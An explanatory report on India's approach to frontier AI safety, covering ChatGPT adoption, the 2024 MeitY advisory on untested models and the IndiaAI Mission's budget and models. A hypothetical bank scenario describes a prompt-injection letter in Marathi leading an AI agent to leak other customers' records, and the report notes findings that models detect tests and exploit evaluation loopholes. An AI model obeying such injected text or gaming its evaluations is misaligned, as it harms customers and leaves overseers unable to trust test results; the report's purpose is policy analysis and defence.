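# How India's government and technology industry approach frontier AI safety

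## Frontier AI safety and India's place in the AI industry

Frontier AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American and none of them Indian, train these models. But India has more weekly users of OpenAI's ChatGPT than any other country, and Indian software firms integrate AI models into the computer systems of clients around the world. When Indian officials, founders and newspapers discuss the dangers of frontier AI, they are mostly talking about systems designed by foreign companies.

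### What counts as frontier AI safety

"Frontier" refers to the leading models at any given time, so a model that was at the frontier in early 2025 no longer is. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, write a program and explain a blood test, unlike an AI system with one job, such as reading X-rays.

The second *International AI Safety Report* is a widely used survey of the risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with advice from a panel of experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including India. They restrict it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Cyberattack is the best documented of the severe risks. A model that can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them is as useful to attackers as to security teams. Bengio and colleagues summarise AI companies' own security analyses,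 which indicate that malicious actors, some with links to states, already use AI tools in their operations.

The evidence on biological misuse is more indirect. The fear is that a model could guide a novice through weapons work that used to require a specialist. Several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their pre-release tests could not rule out meaningful help of this kind. Such results are weaker evidence than a test showing that a model is dangerous, but it would be unethical to run the experiment that would settle the question.

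Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Concern has grown with AI agents, which are models that take actions on computers over many steps with little human direction. Experts disagree about this risk more than about the others. It is also hard to measure. Developers rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

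Much of the practical work follows an "if-then" pattern. A developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, tests each new model for them, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model has them. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025, by the same survey's count, and most risk management was still voluntary.

Responsible AI is a different field from frontier AI safety, though the two share some staff and much of their vocabulary. It deals with bias, privacy, deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) and fraud. Examples include a lender's scoring model that marks down applicants from one community and a scammer who uses a cloned voice to ask a grandmother for money. These harms are already widespread, and most do not require a frontier model, since a modest free one can clone a voice. A lender can audit its own scoring model, and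 a video platform can label or remove a deepfake, but only the developer of a frontier model can change what it is able to do.

The two fields overlap. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact from their 2026 edition but kept scams, fraud and non-consensual intimate imagery, which they classed as malicious use. Indian officials often use "AI safety" to cover both fields and more. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, endorsed evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. He then wrote that for India and the Global South (developing countries collectively), AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness". He also listed fair access to computing power and data as essential, which a frontier-safety researcher in London or San Francisco would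 probably class as development policy.

### How much AI India uses

*Introducing OpenAI for India* (OpenAI, 2026) put the number of weekly ChatGPT users in the country at more than 100 million in February 2026, or about one Indian in fifteen. In November, Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, told *The Economic Times*, an Indian business newspaper, that India now had more weekly users than any other country and that its user base had doubled since January. Singh gave neither a January figure nor a current one, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) points out, so the doubling does not establish that the total has reached 200 million. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, cited internal company data that put the worldwide total close to a billion in July. All of these user counts come from OpenAI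 itself.

Low prices explain part of the growth. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a plan that cost less than five dollars a month, then made it free for a year for Indians who signed up from that November. Future growth may depend on language. *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Singh's remarks, quotes him as saying that most of India does not use English as its main language, so the company's real focus is Hindi and the regional languages.

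Use of Claude, the chatbot of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, looks quite different. For a brief on India, Anthropic analysed about a million conversations from one week in November 2025. Indians accounted for 5.8% of them, second only to Americans, but India ranked 101st out of 116 countries after adjusting for working-age population. Just over half of the Indian use came from Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi. Software accounted for 45.2% of the Indian tasks, the highest share of any country, which suggests that many of the users are engineers at work. The sample covers only consumer accounts, so it misses Indian companies' use of Claude inside their own products.

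That missing part may matter more, because selling software work to others is one of India's largest industries. Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), the annual review by the industry's main trade body, estimates revenue of $315 billion for the financial year that ended in March 2026. Exports bring in $246 billion of that, or 78%. IT services, such as building and running systems for banks, airlines and insurers, make up $149 billion. Software products, which a company designs once and sells many times, make up only $23 billion. The industry employs 5.95 million people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*. The same article reports that Indian IT companies lost about $44 billion in market value in February 2026, amid fears that AI tools would take over their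 work.

India is mainly an AI deployer, meaning a country, company or office that uses AI models, whoever built them. Nasscom estimates the industry's AI revenue at $10–12 billion, under 4% of its total revenue, but deployment is growing. Tata Group, the conglomerate that owns India's largest IT services company, plans to deploy ChatGPT in its own business. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026 and announced partnerships with Indian organisations in business, education and agriculture.

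### How far Indian models are from the frontier

Indian companies train models, some of them with public computing power. Sarvam AI, a start-up, released two in early 2026 that it had trained from scratch in India. *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives the larger one a score of 18 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines results from a range of tests. Sarvam's previous model, an adaptation of one by the French company Mistral, had scored 8. The new score is a real advance, but it is still far below those of the leading American and Chinese models that spring. The index does not measure how well a model handles Marathi or Tamil, which Sarvam cares about.

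Hardware accounts for some of the gap. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research group at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, says India depends on global supply chains for advanced AI chips and that export controls affect its access to them. In the June 2025 ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, the United States had 175 and China had 47. India has had fewer than ten in recent lists. The ranking is a rough guide at best because many private AI data centres are not included.

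CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reported analysts' view that India is not yet pushing the frontier, so wider adoption and managing its consequences are the more immediate concern. The analysts are right about what Indian companies can build, but that doesn't mean frontier risks will stay in the countries that build the models.

### A bank with somebody else's model

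A bank in Pune might rent a model from an American developer to answer customers in its app in English, Hindi, Marathi and Tamil. The bank would send each question to the developer's service and receive an answer. It would not hold the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

At first the assistant only answers customers' questions. It gives a Tamil-speaking customer incorrect information about the penalty for repaying a loan early. This is an ordinary responsible-AI failure. The bank can find it by testing in Tamil, correct it and compensate the customer.

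The bank then lets the assistant open account records, read documents that customers upload, block cards and prepare transfers, which makes it an AI agent. An attacker uploads a letter in Marathi that includes, among ordinary sentences, an instruction to send back the details of other accounts. The model should treat the letter only as text to read, but a model with a weak safeguard follows the instruction. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

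Some invented figures show how the bank could miss this. Suppose the trick works once in 10,000 attempts in English but once in 200 in Marathi, because the developer did most of its safety training in English. Before launch, the bank tries 1,000 attacks, all in English. It has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, in which case the assistant passes. Attackers then make 2,000 attempts in Marathi, and about ten succeed.

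The size of the gap between languages has to be measured for each model. *Next-Billion AI Index* (Rawat, He and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging whether AI systems suit people new to digital technology, argues that broad test suites often miss failures outside English-centred settings and that specialised multilingual tests expose them. The paper is about usefulness rather than resistance to attack, so it supports the direction of the gap in the example but not the numbers.

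In this example, the developer created the weakness, and the bank chose the languages and permissions. The bank can limit the damage by testing in Marathi, keeping the assistant away from other customers' records, and requiring an employee to approve every transfer. But it cannot retrain the model, and it cannot rely on its test results for long, because the developer may replace the model with a newer version that the bank has not tested.

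Moving the model to an Indian data centre would not change this, because the model would still behave as its developer trained it to, even with the data stored in India. OpenAI and Tata are developing data centre capacity in the country. The trade publication Capacity reported that this would let OpenAI's most advanced models run in India and meet requirements for government and mission-critical work.

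Exposure also depends on how much decision-making people leave to AI, and there is a little evidence on this from India. On a five-point scale of how much decision-making users leave to Claude, Anthropic measured 3.60 for Indians, slightly above the 3.38 it measured worldwide. Rawat and colleagues cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which about 57% of respondents in emerging economies, including India, trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in rich ones.

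A bank that bought no AI would still face part of the risk, because an attacker could use a frontier model to find a flaw in the bank's ordinary software.

### Who decides and who speaks

Several Indian offices would have a say in the Pune bank's troubles, and others would comment on them.

| Who | What it is | What it can do about AI |
|---|---|---|
| MeitY | The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which leads on AI policy | Drafts rules and runs public programmes |
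| Principal Scientific Adviser | The government's senior adviser on science and technology | Advises, without power to regulate |
| Reserve Bank of India | The central bank, which also supervises banks | Sets binding rules for banks and many other lenders |
| CERT-In | The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, an agency under MeitY | Receives reports of cyber incidents, issues warnings and directions |
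| IITs | The Indian Institutes of Technology, public technology universities | Do research, build models and tests, supply experts to government committees |
| Nasscom | The technology industry's main trade body | Lobbies and publishes industry data |
| Civil society | Digital-rights groups, think tanks and university policy centres | Publish research, comment on drafts, go to court |

Vaishnaw, the minister, and S. Krishnan, the secretary and most senior civil servant, speak for MeitY most often. In February 2026 Vaishnaw also held the railways and the information and broadcasting portfolios. A minister's remark at a conference carries very different weight from a ministry notice, and newspapers do not always distinguish between them.

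The Reserve Bank has the most direct authority over the bank in the example, since it can tell a bank what to check before giving an AI agent access to customer accounts. That authority does not extend to the American developer. CERT-In would get involved after something had gone wrong.

Companies in India's AI industry have different interests. Nasscom has more than 3,500 members, from AI start-ups to multinationals, so it represents both companies that sell foreign models and companies that would like to replace them. OpenAI and Anthropic now have their own offices and executives in India. The line between industry and other groups is not always clear. Bengio and colleagues list Nasscom among their civil-society reviewers, and Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing in India, supports the project behind the Centre for Society and Policy's work on Indian computing capacity.

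## The March 2024 advisory on untested models

For two weeks in March 2024, MeitY told technology platforms to get the government's permission before offering Indians any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. On 15 March, it dropped the demand and asked for warning labels instead. The demand still matters because approval before release is among the strongest controls a government can put on an AI model.

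### No AI law in 2023

On 5 April 2023, Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", in reply to a question from Shyam Singh Yadav, a member of parliament. According to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*, Sridhar Vembu, the head of the Indian software company Zoho, had written to the government a few days earlier asking it to regulate AI systems immediately.

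According to Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023), the position changed about two months later, when MeitY indicated that it would regulate AI through a planned Digital India Act. The act was meant to update the Information Technology Act of 2000, which predates social media. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a study for the think tank Carnegie India, says the government had swung between hands-off and interventionist approaches since 2022, and attributes this to differing views inside the government.

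The Digital India Act was still unfinished in early 2024. MeitY had indicated that it might add AI duties to its existing rules for online platforms if the act took too long. In March it took the quicker step of issuing an advisory, a letter setting out what the ministry expects of companies.

### A question about the prime minister

Days before the advisory, Google's chatbot Gemini caused a political uproar with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, according to The Wire's *Modi Govt Now Says AI Advisory Only Advisory, Not Regulatory Framework* (2024). Google apologised to the Indian government and called Gemini "unreliable", according to CoinGeek's *India exempts startups in new regulation on releasing AI tools to public*. MeitY also used the word "unreliable" in its advisory.

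The advisory does not mention Gemini or Google. MeitY said it issued the advisory because platforms were failing to carry out their existing duties, and presented it as a follow-up to a letter of 26 December 2023 about misinformation and deepfakes. The link to Gemini therefore rests on timing and press accounts, though it is very plausible.

A general election was also approaching. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) describes the advisory as part of growing scrutiny of foreign technology companies before the vote. Tripathy's *Analysis* (2024), a lawyer's study of the advisory and its replacement, notes that OpenAI representatives had met election officials in February to discuss how to prevent misuse of ChatGPT. Gemini's answer probably prompted the advisory, but officials had been worrying about AI and misinformation for months.

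### What MeitY demanded on 1 March

MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), dated 1 March, required platforms to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before making "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, generative AI, software or algorithms available to users on the "Indian Internet". Platforms also had to label the output as possibly wrong or unreliable, and MeitY suggested a pop-up for users to acknowledge this.

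The rest of the letter told platforms to stop people from using AI to post unlawful material, and to prevent bias, discrimination and threats to the integrity of elections. Any tool that could produce a deepfake was to attach a permanent identifier to its output so that investigators could trace its source. MeitY wanted compliance "with immediate effect" and a report from each company within 15 days.

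MeitY did not say what a company had to submit to get permission or how it would decide. Tripathy points out that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory that could establish whether a model was reliable. Even the most widely used models make mistakes and change constantly, so MeitY could have called any of them unreliable. "Under-testing" could mean either that a model was still in trials or that it had received too little testing. MeitY changed the word to "under-tested" two weeks later.

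The clause was poorly suited to frontier safety. It set no threshold for dangerous capabilities and did not call for evaluations of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The closest provision to this was the general ban on unlawful content, which under the existing rules includes computer viruses. A small customer-service chatbot that often got its facts wrong would have needed permission, while a much more capable model might not have if its developer had tested it well and it rarely made mistakes.

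Tripathy compares the clause with the American executive order of October 2023, which required some AI developers to share their safety test results with the government but not to apply for a licence. MeitY went further by requiring permission, but it asked for much less information about what a model could do.

### Whom it bound

MeitY addressed the advisory to "intermediaries" and "platforms". Indian law defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records for someone else, or provides a service connected with those records. Internet providers, search engines, online marketplaces and social networks all qualify. The law does not define "platform", so companies could not tell whether the advisory also covered businesses that are not intermediaries.

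Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) lists just eight recipients, all large social media services or their owners: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google and YouTube (for Gemini), Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and LinkedIn (for OpenAI), and ShareChat. Only ShareChat is Indian. MeitY had sent the same eight its December letter on deepfakes.

Even for these eight, the advisory's legal force was disputed. MeitY wrote that platforms "must" have permission and warned of prosecution for breaking the Information Technology Act or its rules. But it also used the words "advised" and "requested", and it cited no section of the act that gave it the power to license AI models. For that reason, Tripathy considers the permission clause arguably an overreach. A platform would have had a good legal argument that MeitY could not create a licensing system by letter.

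Ignoring the advisory still carried some risk. Indian law generally protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post, provided they do due diligence, which means making certain checks and giving certain warnings. Much of the advisory restated those duties and applied them to AI. A company might have safely ignored the permission clause, but it could have lost its protection under rules that were already binding if it also ignored the clauses on misinformation.

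### How founders and investors reacted

The letter went out on a Friday, and critics attacked it on social media over the weekend. Hindustan Times' *AI advisory is only for significant platforms, says MoS IT Rajeev Chandrasekhar* quotes Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the American AI search company Perplexity, who called the advisory a "bad move by India". Pratik Desai, the founder of KissanAI, which built a language model for agriculture called Dhenu, wrote that he had been "such a fool" to think he would work on bringing generative AI to India.

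Bindu Reddy, chief executive of the American start-up Abacus AI, objected to putting the Indian bureaucracy between a developer and its users, according to Hindustan Times' *AI advisory not applicable to startups, minister clarifies after ‘bad move’ row*. Martin Casado, a partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also criticised the advisory.

Most of these critics worked at American companies, and none of their firms was among the eight recipients. But they were reading the text as written, and it had no exemption for small companies. Start-up founders in India also complained, according to Business Today. A permission process with no forms and no deadline could be worse for a start-up than a strict one, because the start-up would be unable to plan a launch.

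Indian industry appeared calmer in later interviews. Mohanty and Sahu spoke to 17 officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars in 2024, and none of the industry representatives wanted a separate AI law. One start-up founder argued that India's advantage lay in building applications, and that any rules on deployers should reflect that. But opposition to the March advisory did not always mean opposition to regulation. Microsoft, one of the eight recipients, had proposed new Indian laws for "highly capable AI foundation models", a category much closer to frontier AI than anything in the advisory.

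### The exemption for start-ups

On 4 March, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for electronics and information technology, clarified on X that the permission requirement was "only for large platforms and will not apply to startups". He also argued that permission, labels and user consent were an "insurance policy" for platforms, because consumers could otherwise sue them over untested products.

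That argument has some force for labels, since a company that has warned its users is in a better position when a chatbot gives bad advice. It is weaker for government permission, because Chandrasekhar did not explain how approval would protect a company in court, and no law provided that protection.

The same day, Vaishnaw said the advisory applied to social media platforms and not to those working in healthcare or agriculture, which would have exempted Desai's company. According to The Wire, he also said it was not a "regulatory framework" but advice to "test your model before launching". The letter, however, had required companies to get permission, not just to test their models.

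The exemption was unclear. Indian rules set a threshold of five million users for a "significant social media intermediary", but they do not define a large platform or a start-up for this purpose, and a start-up can have tens of millions of users. The ministers' remarks also had no legal force, so a cautious company could not safely rely on them.

### Labels replace permission

MeitY replaced the first advisory with a new one on 15 March, the day before recipients' reports were due. *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), a note by the law firm AZB & Partners, describes the change as "presumably" a response to industry concerns.

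The Indian Express' *Centre scraps requirement to seek its nod before launching ‘untested’ AI* quotes the new clause, which let companies offer under-tested or unreliable models "only after appropriately labelling the possible inherent fallibility or unreliability of the output". The clause also covered further development of such models, so a company that adapted someone else's model would have to label the result.

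| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Government permission and a label | A label |
| Pop-up warning | Suggested | Suggested, or an equivalent |
| Report to MeitY | Within 15 days | None |
| Unlawful content | Content that breaks the Information Technology Act or its rules | Also content that breaks other laws |
| Possible deepfakes | An identifier that can reveal the tool, user or first creator | Also an identifier for anyone who alters the content |
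| Bias and threats to elections | Platforms to prevent both | No change |

The second advisory was looser on releasing models but stricter on some kinds of content, and it contained none of the exemptions the ministers had announced. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), a note from another law firm, interprets it as covering all intermediaries and platforms, whatever their size. On this reading, a start-up that Chandrasekhar had exempted on 4 March was covered again on 15 March, though it now needed a label rather than a permit.

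Labelling a chatbot is easy, and Tripathy thought a minimal disclaimer would do. However, JSA notes that MeitY did not say which kinds of label it would accept. Other duties were much harder to meet. Many Indian languages give nouns a grammatical gender, so a test for gender bias designed for English will not work well in Hindi or Marathi. Tracing a message to its first creator had already caused technical problems for WhatsApp.

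A label also protects only some people. It may stop a farmer from trusting a chatbot's advice on pesticides, but it does nothing for the victims of someone who uses the same model to write malicious software. Replacing permission with labels removed the government's only chance to stop the release of a frontier model that could cause severe harm, though MeitY had never set up the tests it needed to make that decision well.

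The second advisory was probably not binding either. AZB & Partners considered it a set of recommendations, because MeitY had again not relied on a specific power in the act to issue it. It remained in force in November 2024, when Mohanty and Sahu published their study.

### Did the episode make officials wary?

Some of what followed is consistent with the backlash having taught Indian officials to avoid requiring approval before release. In May 2024, Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, told a business audience that the government would regulate AI in a way that did not deter innovation. He saw an advantage in regulating later than other countries and learning from their mistakes, according to Inc42's *India’s AI Regulations Won’t Deter Innovation* (2024). The Governance Guidelines of November 2025 were non-binding, and EY's *AI governance guidelines*, a consultancy's commentary, contrasts their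 flexible approach with the more prescriptive tone of the earlier advisories.

None of this shows that the March episode was the cause. Krishnan said his model was the way the government had drafted its data protection law. EY compared two policies and did not report what officials had learned from the first. Eleven months before the advisory, Vaishnaw had told parliament that the government was not planning an AI law, so a preference for light regulation cannot simply be a result of the backlash.

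The most direct evidence suggests that MeitY did not change its mind. An official told Mohanty and Sahu that the advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. This account is not conclusive, because the official was anonymous and blaming another agency for an unpopular advisory is convenient. But it is consistent with the ministry's usual preference for a "light touch". If the account is right, the backlash mainly helped people at MeitY who had been reluctant from the start.

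Other officials doubted that less regulation was the answer. One who helped to frame India's AI policy told the same researchers that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. A member of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council had published a report in favour of "proactive regulatory intervention". Nadkarni (2026) reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that Vaishnaw indicated in June 2026 that the government might depart from its earlier stated stance on governing AI.

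## The IndiaAI Mission and the models it pays for

On 7 March 2024, six days after MeitY told platforms to get permission for untested models, the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme to help Indians build their own AI. Its budget is ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is 10 million), or about $1.2 billion. Most of the money is for computing time, Indian models and start-ups. Funding AI developers gives the government a way other than legislation to influence how they test their models.

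### The budget and its safety share

The mission has seven parts, which officials call pillars. MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, lists each pillar's share of the budget as follows.

| Pillar | What it pays for | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Subsidised time on AI chips | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian general-purpose and specialised models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
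| Startup Financing | Funding for AI start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships, courses and training labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for fields such as health and farming | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | A shared library of data | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Research and tools for responsible AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | Running costs | 102.69 | 1.0% |

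The safety pillar gets 0.197% of the mission's budget, which rounds to the commonly quoted 0.2%. Computing gets 223 times as much. MeitY's *इंडिया एआई मिशन का कार्यान्वयन* (2026), a reply in Hindi to the Lok Sabha, gave the same amounts two years later. The pillar's first eight research projects were on responsible AI, including bias and privacy.

The mission spends more than this 0.2% on safety in the broad sense, because developers also pay for safety training out of their model budgets. GenLoop, one of the teams the mission selected to build models, is working on content moderation in all 22 of India's scheduled languages. But developers decide how much of this work to do, and the budget reserves only ₹20.46 crore for safety.

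Spending has been far below the allocations. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), a think tank's analysis of the national budget, puts it at ₹19.24 crore in the year to March 2025. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the following year, cut that to ₹800 crore, and then budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. If it spends all of the ₹800 crore and the ₹1,000 crore, the mission will have used about 17.5% of its five-year budget after three years.

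The agency that runs the mission had received ₹400.94 crore by 9 February 2026, according to another parliamentary reply cited by veda.ng, an independent blog. That reply did not break down spending by pillar, so it does not show how much of the safety money had been spent.

### How a team gets computing time

The mission offers time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. The official announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, promised at least 10,000 GPUs. By March 2026 there were 38,231, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Private cloud companies own nearly all of these chips and rent them out through a government portal at agreed prices.

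According to the Centre for Society and Policy, an applicant to the portal registers, proves its identity and submits a short proposal listing the hardware it needs. A senior researcher who wants no subsidy and asks for at most 50 GPUs and 5,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour) gets them automatically if they are available. For requests of the same size, students need an endorsement from an authorised institution, and start-ups need clearance from a centre linked to MeitY.

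Anyone who wants more, or wants a subsidy, has to go through a committee, which judges the project's clarity, national importance and social benefit, as well as the team's experience. The subsidy can cover up to 40% of the computing cost.

Officials often quote a price of ₹65 per GPU hour, which veda.ng points out is close to the price of entry-level chips. An H100, an Nvidia chip widely used to train large models, costs ₹153 an hour on demand, or about ₹92 after the maximum subsidy. Both prices are still cheap compared with those of international cloud companies, which the Centre for Society and Policy found charge the equivalent of ₹325 to ₹363 an hour for Nvidia's older A100.

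Government bodies ran 78 of the 190 projects the mission had approved by March 2026. Another 46 belonged to start-ups and small firms, 30 to early-stage start-ups and 27 to academics and researchers. But the Takshashila Institution calculates that over 85% of the computing subsidy went to a few builders of Indian generative AI models, including Sarvam, BharatGen, Soket and Gnani.

It is unclear how many of the chips are in use. The Centre for Society and Policy counted 22,754 allocated GPUs on the portal in November 2025. But according to veda.ng, the *Economic Times* reported on a letter in which the mission told its cloud providers that they had committed 33,099 GPUs, that it had assigned 12,638 of these, and that users were running only 7,418. If the lower figures are right, something other than a shortage of chips held most Indian teams back.

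The government nevertheless planned to add 20,000 more GPUs. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (October 2026) reported that the mission's suppliers were likely to look for customers abroad. Weak demand in India or better prices elsewhere could explain this.

### What 93 lakh GPU hours could do

The most widely quoted measure of the mission's computing support comes from Vaishnaw's written reply to the Lok Sabha on 22 July 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*, he said the mission had supported 237 projects and sanctioned more than 93.18 lakh GPU hours. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, repeated the figure in August. Officials approved these hours, but the teams may not have used them yet.

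93.18 lakh hours is 9.318 million hours. The average project therefore got about 39,300 hours, equivalent to 55 chips running for a month. That is plenty for adapting an existing model to a new language. A company with 100,000 chips would use all 9.318 million hours in just under four days.

This comparison probably understates the mission's size. The Centre for Society and Policy reports that the mission had committed about ₹440 crore in subsidies by November 2025. But at ₹150 an hour, roughly the rate for a high-end chip, 9.318 million hours would cost ₹140 crore, of which the subsidy could cover at most ₹56 crore.

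Sarvam's award is also inconsistent with the minister's figure. According to press reports cited by veda.ng, the company was awarded 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU hours. That is nearly twice the total for all 237 projects. The most likely explanation is that the minister's figure leaves out the large awards to model builders.

The Takshashila Institution refers to more than ₹1,100 crore of computing subsidy "disbursed", but the agency cannot have paid out that much cash if it had received only ₹401 crore. The figure may be the full computing bill before the subsidy, because 40% of it is ₹440 crore, the subsidy that the Centre for Society and Policy found. If so, it would buy about 73 million GPU hours at ₹150 an hour. The company with 100,000 chips would need a month to use these up, instead of four days.

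### The models launched in February 2026

The mission chose Sarvam first, in April 2025. It added Soket, Gnani and Gan in May, as the Press Information Bureau's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) announced. It added eight more teams in September. The mission received more than 500 proposals, and by July 2026 the government had identified 20 for support, 12 for large models and eight for small ones.

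Many of the projects are specialised. Shodh AI is building a model with 7 billion parameters to help discover new materials, and Intellihealth is building one with 20 billion to interpret electrical signals from the brain. (Parameters are another name for a model's weights, and their count is a rough guide to its size.)

Four of the developers launched models at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. The sizes below for BharatGen, Gnani and Soket are those they planned to reach with mission support, and the models they launched may be smaller.

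| Developer | Parameters | Purpose | Languages | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | 30 billion and 105 billion | General text, reasoning and code | 10 major Indian languages and English | Anyone may download, change and sell them |
| BharatGen | 2 billion to 1 trillion (planned) | General use, with text and other media | Many Indian languages | Open source (planned) |
| Gnani | 14 billion (planned) | Live speech | Many Indian languages | Not specified |
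| Soket | 120 billion (planned) | General text | Many Indian languages | Open source (planned) |

Sarvam trained the larger of its two models on 12 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and the smaller one on 16 trillion. Both have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each token, so they are cheaper to run than their size suggests. According to daily.dev's *Open-sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, a summary of the company's technical post, the larger model is competitive with DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Those models came out in early 2025, so even by Sarvam's own comparison, its larger model was about a year behind the frontier when it launched.

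The government says some of the new Indian models beat leading frontier models on regional tests, especially at understanding documents. That claim is consistent with Sarvam's low general score from Artificial Analysis, because a model can be very good at reading a scanned Tamil form and still weak at advanced mathematics.

BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, received the largest grant. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build* puts it at ₹988 crore, half of the mission's allocation for models. The consortium aims to serve farming, health, education, finance and law. Its planned trillion-parameter model would be almost ten times the size of Sarvam's.

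By August 2026, the government also listed a video-generation model from Avataar AI among the mission's results, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The list, which was not meant to be complete, included models from Sarvam, Gnani and BharatGen but none from Soket. Developers keep the intellectual property in what they build.

### What the developers disclose about safety

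In January 2025, Vaishnaw promised a "safe & secure indigenous AI model", according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. Sarvam has since said that it wrote an internal specification of how a model should behave, based on the "constitutions" that some frontier companies publish, and collected examples of standard and India-specific risks. It said it also used automated red-teaming, in which software searches for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and trained its models on safe answers to those prompts.

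These methods are sensible and similar to those of larger companies, but Sarvam's explanation of them includes no test results. It does not give the share of harmful requests that the finished models refuse, the languages in which the company attacked them, or the India-specific risks it considered. It also does not mention any evaluation of whether the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

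There is even less information about the other projects. The Centre for Society and Policy's summaries of the 12 teams give size, field and purpose, but no safety results.

Outside researchers have tested some of Sarvam's earlier models for bias. *BharatBBQ* (2025) tests whether models rely on stereotypes when answering questions in English and seven Indian languages. Sarvam-M, the Mistral-based model, had a lower bias score than the older Sarvam-1 in all eight languages. In Tamil, with the instructions also in Tamil and no worked examples, Sarvam-1 scored 0.43 and Sarvam-M scored 0.20. Under the same conditions, Sarvam-M was more biased in English than in any of the Indian languages.

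Tests for misuse specific to India are newer. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a framework published in July, covers requests for help with fraud involving Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and UPI, the instant payment network. Its developers knew of no earlier evaluation of this kind. The framework also tests whether role play, false claims of authority and increasing pressure can get a model to drop its refusals. Sarvam launched its models five months before the framework was published, so it could not have used it before the launch, though it may have run similar tests of its own.

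The lack of published cyber and biological evaluations probably poses little danger with current models. Sarvam's best model is much weaker than the leading ones, some of which are free to download, so a capable attacker would have little reason to choose it. Larger Indian models could change that. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, and users can remove the safety training by training the model further, so the developer has to find any dangerous ability before an open release.

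Prompt injection is a more immediate concern. Sarvam trained its models on records of software agents using tools and making decisions over many steps, so customers are likely to build agents with them. A malicious letter in Marathi would pose the same threat to the bank in Pune whether it ran Sarvam's model or an American one. But with Sarvam's model, the bank would hold the weights, so it could keep one version for as long as it liked, test it in Marathi and retrain it if it failed.

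#### Do the funding terms require safety tests?

The committee's four criteria for subsidised computing do not include safety evaluation, though a reviewer could raise it under social benefit. The reported terms of Sarvam's award are all financial. According to press reports that veda.ng cites, the government agreed to pay ₹98.68 crore of a ₹246.71 crore computing bill, the maximum 40%, in return for debt that converts into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* links the deal to a funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion.

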